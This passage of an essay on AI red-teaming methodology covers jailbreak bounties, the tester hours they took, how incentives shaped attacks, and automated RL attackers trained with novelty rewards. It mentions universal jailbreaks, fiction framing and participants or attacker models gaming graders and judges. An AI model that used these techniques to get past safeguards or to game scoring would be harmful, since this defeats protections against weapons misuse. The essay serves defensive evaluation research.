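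No one recorded participants' hours as they worked, so the researchers estimated them from activity logs. They divided time into equal blocks and counted a person as working throughout any block in which they sent a message. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the block. If someone sends one message at 10:05 and another at 10:50, five-minute blocks give ten minutes of work, while one-hour blocks give an hour. The researchers chose the block length whose estimates best matched the hours reported by 69 participants, who each received $50 for answering a survey, and applied it to everyone.

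This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The average active participant therefore worked about 26 hours, with an interval of 18 to 41. Excluding messages sent too quickly for a person to have typed them changed the total by less than 150 hours. The interval doesn't allow for the possibility that most people in the survey overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

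Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were eligible. By the half-detail standard, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions and none answered all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. The programme took about 42 hours per report and more than 500 hours for each of the nine best.

Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, the same hourly rate it paid Upwork workers in 2022. The Upwork workers could count on that rate, but a bounty participant whose attacks all failed would have earned nothing except perhaps the survey fee.

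### What the first pay rule encouraged

Most of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by defeating the defence. Participants obtained answers that were very long or only loosely related to the forbidden question but contained enough of the expected points to pass. The researchers thought many of these answers would be much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. Some of the 4,720 hours therefore went into learning how to satisfy the grader.

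The pay rule also gave participants no reason to improve an answer once it had half the expected detail. The researchers acknowledge that a better incentive might have produced stronger attacks.

None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without such classifiers. As in the shop example, blocking known attacks seems to have made people look for something else. But much of what they found was a weakness in the scoring, and knowing about it would not help Anthropic repair the defence.

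One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but a mistake in Anthropic's setup had let some text through after a classifier flagged it. The bounty had uncovered a serious fault of a kind it wasn't designed to find. A rule that paid only for defeating the classifiers would give testers little reason to report such faults.

### Paying more for one strategy that works everywhere

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes four later campaigns, each against a different version of the defence. Participants now had eight questions, and the top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. For the last two campaigns, Anthropic raised it to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75 per cent of the detail that an unprotected model gave, so participants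 had a reason to keep improving an answer after it had passed.

Paying for universality changes which search is worth the time. Imagine a tester with 20 hours left and a strategy that answers three of the eight questions. The tester has a 20 per cent chance of extending it to all eight, or a 60 per cent chance of finding an unrelated strategy that also answers three. With made-up payments, the average gains are:

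| Pay rule | Extending the first strategy | Looking for a second strategy |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 per question answered in each report | 0.2 × 5 × $3,000 = $3,000 | 0.6 × 3 × $3,000 = $5,400 |
| $35,000 for all eight questions, otherwise $1,000 per question | 0.2 × ($35,000 − $3,000) = $6,400 | 0.6 × 3 × $1,000 = $1,800 |

The first rule favours trying a different strategy, so the developer will probably learn about two separate weaknesses. The second rule favours spending another 20 hours on the same strategy, although this adds nothing four times out of five.

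Anthropic had a good reason to prefer universal jailbreaks. Its researchers argue that to make such a weapon, someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps, so an attack that gets one question answered does much less harm than one that gets them all answered. A company worried about many unrelated harms would have less reason to pay this way.

Paying for universality also makes the largest reward depend on the hardest question. In the first bounty, only four reports answered the most resistant question, while over 30 answered the easiest. Under the newer rule, a tester who can already get answers to the easy questions should spend most of the remaining time on the hard ones, so the developer learns less about how many ways there are to get the easy ones answered. Since all the questions concern the same few kinds of weapon, the developer learns nothing about faults in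 other subjects, even from a complete success.

### Why serious finds became rarer

The researchers counted an attack as a serious find, or "high-risk vulnerability", if it answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Such finds fell from 0.01871 per thousand messages in the first of the four campaigns to 0.00505 in the last:

| Defence | Messages | Serious finds | Messages per find | Time reported by finders |
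|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 27 hours on average for the four attacks that answered all eight questions |
| One classifier that reads replies in context | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 100 hours for the one attack that answered all eight |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 33 hours on average |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 30 hours |

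The improved defence can't be credited with the whole fall, because too much else changed. The model tested went from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first campaign to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. By the last two campaigns, Anthropic had also replaced four of the questions, shown participants the old ones with their scoring criteria, and changed the rewards.

Participants had clearer guidance and could earn more from a universal jailbreak. Both changes should have made serious finds more common, so the fall in such finds is some evidence that the defence improved. But the new questions may have been harder, which would have made serious finds less common.

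Anthropic also stopped charging messages against participants' credits, which gave testers less reason to think before sending each one and let them try many variations. If someone finds the same attack after the same 30 hours but sends twice as many messages, finds per message halve even though the defence is no stronger. In the last campaign, participants sent about 114 messages per estimated hour, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that software sent many of them.

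Some participants may have used the access for ordinary work, which would also lower the rate. Anthropic tried to exclude them by counting only people with more than 5 per cent of their messages blocked, but it counted all of those people's messages, including any harmless ones.

Chance could explain much of the difference too. If the first and last defences were equally hard to break and each find were independent, the probability that the last campaign produced at most one of their 14 combined finds would still be about 15 per cent. For the first two campaigns, which used the same rewards and questions, the equivalent probability of at most two finds in the second is about 25 per cent. The evidence for a real difference is stronger when the three later campaigns are combined. They produced eight finds in 993,000 messages, and the probability of so few is about 4.5 per cent, though combining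 them mixes the old and new pay rules.

The second and third campaigns had almost identical rates even though the defence, questions, guidance and rewards had all changed. A stronger incentive may have cancelled out a stronger defence, or neither may have mattered much. Anthropic could measure the effect of the rewards by randomly assigning participants to the old or new payments while they attacked the same system. With so few serious finds, it would probably need to compare a more frequent outcome, such as the number of questions each person answered.

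Nobody in the first bounty got the model to answer all ten questions, while four attacks in the next campaign got it to answer all eight. The top reward rose from $15,000 to at least $25,000, but the defence also became less strict. The first defence refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and the next refused less than 0.1 per cent. The larger reward may have helped, but the looser defence is at least as likely an explanation.

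The 13 serious finds against the first defence in the table may also include many versions of the same few ideas, since Anthropic's researchers describe its weaknesses as two classes of attack.

### Ten minutes for a known attack, seven hours for a new one

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute gives the clearest figures on how long experts take to find known and new attacks. The Institute tested whether two models released six months apart would help with biological misuse. Its experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known flaw. They needed more than seven hours to break the second and had to develop a new universal jailbreak.

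The second test took about 40 times as long, but the extra time reflects more than a stronger defence. In the first test, the experts only had to find and apply an existing attack, while in the second they had to invent one. If the second model had had the same defences but one overlooked public flaw, its test might also have taken ten minutes.

The figures also don't show that giving people seven hours will by itself make them inventive. They record only the time to a first success, and on the first model a known attack was enough. It is unclear whether the experts could have found a new attack on that model in another seven hours. An organiser could test this by disallowing attacks that use the publicly known flaw and letting the experts continue.

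The time needed to jailbreak a model can depend as much on the subject of the request as on the model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the Institute's red team, reported that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A company that tested this model for an hour on each subject would probably find the weakness for other harmful requests but miss the one for biological misuse.

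The UK AI Security Institute thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, while experts needed many hours to jailbreak others. It is therefore risky to base a session length on results from another developer's model.

An expert can also make far more attempts in an hour than a crowdworker. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the Institute's team using a custom program to send thousands of automated prompts to one system. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the seven hours in the earlier test, but the subject was different and the team's tools and experience may have improved, so the two times can't show whether safeguards got stronger.

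### Testers who come back for the next model

Counting only the hours spent on one model leaves out what testers learned from earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the safety testing of models released in July, reports that four private organisations looked for universal jailbreaks for more than a month. They had worked on several earlier launches, and OpenAI says that many testers build up their knowledge and techniques over time. A new team given the same amount of time would have to spend some of it learning what these testers already knew.

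Returning testers can reuse old strategies quickly, which makes them good at checking fixes. They may also have more time for new ideas, because they don't need to learn the system. But they could miss weaknesses that their usual methods don't reach. Mäntylä and Itkonen's results on software testing suggest that adding some new people is useful even when the regular testers are skilled.

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks it reported. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking-related requests in every round, often within hours. Its testers could see the exact wording of the safety policies and the classifiers' verdicts as they worked. Ordinary attackers would not have this information, so they would probably need longer to find the same attacks.

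Repairs between rounds push testers towards new attacks, but the next attack may closely resemble the last. The Institute expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to those it had already reported.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a different result for the next major model. Four private organisations again tested the safeguards, but none found a jailbreak that met the severity criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to make the model do something OpenAI intended to block, while leaving it capable enough to do it well. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the teams spent, so it's hard to tell how reassuring the result is. Two days of testing by each team would be much weaker evidence than a month.

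OpenAI's own tests of Astra, which relied heavily on software, separated old attacks from new ones. Neither previously reported hacking jailbreaks nor systematic variations of established attacks led to a qualifying exploit (a working method of breaking into software) on the benchmark OpenAI used. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The results aren't directly comparable, because getting help is easier than completing an exploit, but a campaign that only repeated and varied known attacks would have missed those jailbreaks.

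### Novelty and duplicates in bounty terms

By 2026, Anthropic was no longer the only company offering bounties for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI announced a public one in April, alongside GPT-5.5, according to F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). A universal jailbreak can be years old, so whether these bounties encourage new strategies depends on their other requirements.

Anthropic reports that payment in its campaigns depended on the number of questions answered and, later, on the detail of the answers. It doesn't mention a bonus for novelty or explain what happened when two people reported the same strategy. Anthropic may have had a rule about duplicates, but readers can't judge its effect from the published results.

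A rule that pays only the first reporter would especially hurt testers who make long searches. Suppose a 30-hour search has a 10 per cent chance of winning $35,000, or about $117 an hour on average. A 50 per cent chance that somebody else has already reported the same attack would cut that to about $58, and the tester would learn of the duplicate only after doing the work. Many bugs in ordinary software bounties take less time to find, so testers lose less work when a rival reports one first.

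Paying everyone in full has the opposite problem, because friends could share one attack and each collect $35,000. A developer could pay the first reporter in full and give a smaller reward to others who show they worked independently. It could also publish a list of strategies that no longer earn money, like the handout at DEF CON in 2023, as long as the list doesn't help real attackers.

In the last two campaigns described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, participants had to document how they developed their attacks and estimate how long this took. Such records would help a developer decide whether two people had worked independently. They could also show whether the people who succeeded began with a known attack and improved it or spent their time on something new, which the published totals don't show.

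### What a short test can claim

The one serious find in the last Anthropic campaign took the person or team responsible 30 hours, but participants together worked an estimated 1,736 hours. Anyone running a similar test should plan for the total, because nobody knows in advance who will succeed.

If finds arrived at random at a steady rate of one per 1,736 hours, the probability of at least one in T hours would be 1 − e^(−T/1,736):

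| Total hours of testing | Probability of at least one serious find |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2% |
| 500 | 25% |
| 1,736 | 63% |
| 5,200 | 95% |

At that rate, a 40-hour test would miss the weakness 98 times out of 100. But the rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single find. If finds occur at random, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 310 to nearly 70,000 hours per find.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the rate when testers find nothing. Nobody in that campaign found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all eight questions. If universal jailbreaks turned up on average once every 580 hours, the probability of finding none in 1,736 hours would be about 5 per cent. The result is therefore good evidence against a much higher rate, but it's compatible with one every 600 hours.

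These calculations treat every hour as equally useful, which is unlikely to be true when an attack takes days to develop. If the weakness takes one person at least 30 hours of continuous work to find, 43 people working for 40 hours each might find it, but 1,736 people working for an hour each will not. In that case longer sessions would be better, whereas in the jEdit experiment many short sessions found more faults than a few long ones. If testers have to work in short sessions, organisers can let each one continue from the previous tester's notes, though this makes it harder to measure how long one person would have needed.

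Short tests can still support modest claims. Suppose 20 experts work separately for ten hours each and none finds a universal jailbreak. If each had a 14 per cent chance of succeeding, all 20 would fail about 5 per cent of the time. The organisers could therefore conclude that a similar expert would probably have less than a 14 per cent chance in ten hours. If 60 experts all failed, that upper limit would drop to about 5 per cent. Neither result would show what an expert could do in 100 hours, the time taken to find the slowest of Anthropic's universal jailbreaks.

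Other people may also succeed where a bounty's participants fail. In the third of Anthropic's later campaigns, no participant got the system to answer all eight questions with a single attack. Expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, but this took substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system covered by its trends report. When a bounty's participants find no universal jailbreak, the developer should therefore report how long they worked, what tools and access they had, and how much they could have earned.

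## Automated attackers trained with and without a reward for novelty

Researchers can use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to train one language model to attack another. The attacker writes attacks, a judge (usually another model) scores the target's replies, and training makes the higher-scoring attacks more likely. Researchers can change the reward while keeping the attacker, the target and the instructions the same, which is hard to do with people.

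### What the reward pays for

The simplest reward that includes novelty is

reward = success + w × novelty

Success is the judge's score for how badly the target misbehaved, novelty is how much the attack differs from earlier attacks, and w is the weight given to novelty. If w is zero, the attacker can keep earning the full reward by repeating one successful attack. If w is positive, a repeat earns less than the original did, so the attacker may earn more by trying something else. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) used a reward of this form. It compared each attack with all those the attacker had written earlier in training, and added to the reward a penalty for drifting from natural language and a bonus for randomness.

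Suppose that software attacks the shop's chatbot and gets these made-up scores:

| Attack | Success | Novelty | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 2 | Success × novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded manager story | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| Hard-luck story | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| New message that does no harm | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

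The hard-luck story gets the highest reward with a weight of 1, but the harmless message does with a weight of 2, which is why Hong and colleagues warn that researchers must tune the weight. Rehse and colleagues multiplied the two scores in their experiments with people. This method gives harmless messages no reward, but it also gives none to a promising approach that hasn't worked yet.

Hong and colleagues raised the attacker's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, from 0.7 to 2.0. This made the attacks more varied, but less so than the novelty reward did. A more random attacker can still repeat earlier attacks, because its reward doesn't depend on them.

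### The first tests, in 2023 and 2024

*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained attackers to make GPT-2-xl, a small model from 2019, produce toxic text. The reward combined a toxicity score with the distance between the prompts in each batch. Across two runs, an average of 31 per cent of the target's outputs were toxic, compared with under 1 per cent when it wrote without prompts. When the researchers removed the distance term from the reward, the attacker's prompts became repetitive and consisted almost entirely of "would" and "you", and none of them made the target produce toxic text.

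The attacker therefore lost its success as well as its variety. The researchers saw another collapse without the diversity term in a second experiment, where they tried to get a version of GPT-3 to make false statements. But their reward compared attacks only within a batch, so an attacker could have repeated the same varied set in every batch without losing any reward.

Hong and colleagues close that gap by comparing each attack with all earlier ones. Against models trained to follow instructions, their novelty reward increased the variety of attacks and the number that succeeded. The novelty bonus for people, by contrast, reduced harassment and left novelty almost unchanged. The results may differ because the bonus for people rewarded new replies rather than new attacks. When Hong and colleagues rewarded an attacker for variety in the target's replies, its attacks were less varied than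 those of an attacker rewarded for new attacks.

Some of the successes may be errors by the judge. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that drew replies judged toxic from a version of Llama 2 trained to avoid such replies. In one published example, the model's reply is a polite explanation that a language model can't become a doctor, and the judge gives it a 94 per cent probability of being toxic. A novelty reward can lead an attacker to new ways of triggering such errors, much as some participants in Anthropic's first bounty learned to satisfy the grader.

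In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explained why earlier methods tended to be either repetitive or ineffective. An attacker trained only for success learns to repeat nearly the same successful attack. A model that is only prompted for attacks writes varied ones, but it hasn't been trained to make them work.

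The OpenAI team therefore split the task in two. A language model first produced a wide range of goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then attempted each goal repeatedly and was rewarded for succeeding and for differing from its previous attempts. One version removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so the attacker had to change its style or tactics to earn the novelty reward. The researchers multiplied the parts of the reward and penalised long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise earn the novelty reward by adding irrelevant text.

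They tested the methods on GPT-4 Turbo, training each attacker three times:

| Method | Success rate | Variety of attacks | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking an untrained attacker | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's method, any difference counts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI's method, only style counts | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

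The style reward produced far more variety than training for success alone, but it lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points. Results also varied widely between runs, and the measure of variety was imperfect. Attacks from Hong and colleagues' method looked fairly uniform to human readers, even though their diversity scores seemed high. OpenAI's attackers largely ignored their assigned goals. When the researchers counted only replies that met the specific goal, the two versions that made repeated attempts had a success rate of 3 per cent.

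### What happens when only success pays

More recent attackers still come to use a narrower range of attacks when they aren't rewarded for novelty. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained attackers and targets together and found that the attackers settled on a few ways of framing their requests. They tried two methods of keeping the attacker's word choices varied. One was hard to tune and helped only slightly, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

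Tava tried to reproduce this narrowing in the November 2026 study whose measurements of variety appeared earlier. In each of three runs, an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 forbidden requests, then updated itself based on which attacks had worked. It did this 24 times, producing 36,864 attacks per run. After every second update, the target model, Phi-4-mini, trained to refuse the successful attacks.

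The attacker's update depended on how each attack compared with the other 15 on the same request. If four succeeded, training made those four more likely and the other twelve less likely. If all 16 succeeded, none was better than average, so those attacks contributed nothing to the update, even if they were almost identical.

Before training, Tava defined a loss of diversity as a fall of at least a quarter in the average distance between attacks on the same request. The whole 95 per cent interval also had to lie beyond a quarter, and success had to remain well above its starting level. No run met this definition after four or eight rounds, but all three did after twelve. The evidence that diversity fell is strong, but it is less certain that it fell by more than a quarter among attacks of similar length, because the intervals for that comparison included smaller falls. Tava also decided when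 to stop after seeing late results, which may make the intervals look too favourable.

The runs narrowed by similar amounts but ended with different mixtures of strategies. In one, 79 per cent of the final successes used hypothetical framing, such as presenting the request as fiction. In another, the most common strategy accounted for only 32 per cent. Attacks can therefore become more alike even when several strategies remain in use, which a count of strategies would not show.

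A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause. Tava trained one attacker against a target that kept updating and another against a target that never changed. Halfway through, the attacker facing the unchanging target had lost 50 per cent of its variety, compared with 11 per cent for the other. By the end, the losses were 48 and 45 per cent. Repairing the target seems to have delayed the loss of variety but not prevented it. Similarly, weakening the manager story in the shop example gives testers a reason to search only until they find something else that works.

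Each version was run only once, and the two attackers differed noticeably even before the first repair, so the length of the delay is uncertain. The repairs were also small, and a developer who blocked a whole strategy might have more effect.

In the follow-up, the attacker also came to rely on an opening that worked only modestly better than the alternatives. Late in training against the updating target, the most common four-word opening appeared in 83 to 88 per cent of attacks. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for attacks with other openings. Tava thinks the success-only reward probably caused this reliance, but neither study tried adding a novelty reward.

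### Rewarding strategies instead of wording

In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded an automated attacker for varying its strategies. An attack earned one bonus for using strategies that were underused in the other attacks on the same request, and another if its content differed from theirs after the researchers removed the effect of the topic. Only sufficiently effective attacks earned these bonuses. Against three leading models, the attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as the strongest competing method for the same number of successful attacks.

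Removing the effectiveness threshold gave the most varied attacks but reduced first-attempt success from 67 to 41 per cent. This supports Walter's suggestion of requiring a minimum level of harm before a novelty bonus applies, although the evidence comes from software attacking one small model with 30 requests. At least one of five attempts worked on every request when diversity had a low weight, but on only 73 per cent of requests when the weight was six times as high.

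However, the judge labelled strategies from a fixed list, so the strategy reward could not detect one missing from the list. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their list can't incorporate new strategies as they emerge. The method is therefore better evidence about spreading attacks across known strategies than about inventing new ones.

Adding a diversity reward can also make training fail. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed set written before training. With one group of settings, the attacks became more varied and worked better on goals the attacker had not trained on. With the settings that had worked best without this reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. Each result comes from a single run.

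The automated attackers kept most of their variety even without a diversity reward, probably because each instruction included a specific goal and a suggested way to disguise it. Organisers could similarly assign each human tester a different starting strategy, which would be simpler than calculating a bonus for every message.

Another option is to change the attacker's objective. *Stable-GFlowNet* trains it to produce attacks in proportion to their reward. If the manager story had twice the reward of the hard-luck story, the attacker would use it twice as often instead of all the time. *DiveR-CT* (2024) argues that earlier methods of this kind gave the attacker no incentive to look for types of attack it had not yet found. It also reports that rewards based on past attacks encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

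### How far the comparison with people goes

Both software and people can drift towards whatever the reward favours. Tava's attackers converged on a common opening, and some of Anthropic's crowdworkers filled in templates. But the software needed thousands of attacks before its range narrowed, while a person can see why the manager story works after it succeeds once, and repeat it for the rest of the session. The professionals in *Render Before Reading* averaged twenty attacks an hour, and at that rate one of Tava's runs would take a person about 1,840 hours.

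People also arrive knowing public attacks, and if an organiser announces that the manager story no longer earns money, they can drop it immediately. A trained attacker changes only after it has tried something else and received a better score. But software doesn't get tired, and two scores can't distract it in the way Walter thinks they distracted participants in the novelty experiments.

For finding new failures, the most important difference between people and automated attackers is where their ideas come from. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the attacks that the attacker produces, so a novelty reward has no effect on strategies the attacker never tries. A person can draw on knowledge from outside the exercise, as the DEF CON winner did by remembering a lawyer who got into trouble for using ChatGPT. People can also notice a harm that the judge has no category for, such as a speech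 model imitating the user's voice.

### Giving known attacks to software

These differences suggest using software to repeat and vary known attacks, and saving people's time for new ones. Recent evidence supports using software this way. Song and colleagues' trained attacker takes about 0.05 seconds to write an attack. It trained only against a small Llama model, yet at least one of its ten attempts worked on Claude Opus 4.6 for 71 per cent of the requests in one test set. GPT-Red also succeeded more often than people on scenarios that both had attacked.

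There is weaker evidence that testers freed from known attacks will discover more new ones. OpenAI argued in 2024 that people contribute a diversity of issues and attacks while automation adds scale, but that doesn't imply people would find more new attacks if automation handled the known ones. Padmakumar and colleagues leave to future work whether their attacker would help human red teamers explore a wider range of behaviour. None of these studies compared human teams with and without this division of labour.

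It is also risky to assume that software has covered the known attacks. By the end of Tava's follow-up, every attacker could break the original target on all 26 test requests within eight attempts, including the two attackers that had lost nearly half their variety. An organiser who looked only at that perfect score might tell people to ignore known strategies that the software had hardly tried. It would be safer to check the software's results against a list of public strategies first, and run any that are missing.

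An organiser could test the plan by randomly assigning experts to two groups with equal hours and pay. One group would start from scratch, while the other would receive the software's findings and earn nothing for repeating them. The organiser would run the software for both groups but hide its results from the first, then count only the human findings that appeared in neither those results nor the public literature. If the second group found more, the division of labour would have helped. If it found fewer, the testers may have needed practice with known attacks before they could invent their own, or seeing the software's examples may have narrowed their thinking. A third group that learns which strategies no longer earn money, but doesn't see the attacks, would help separate these explanations.
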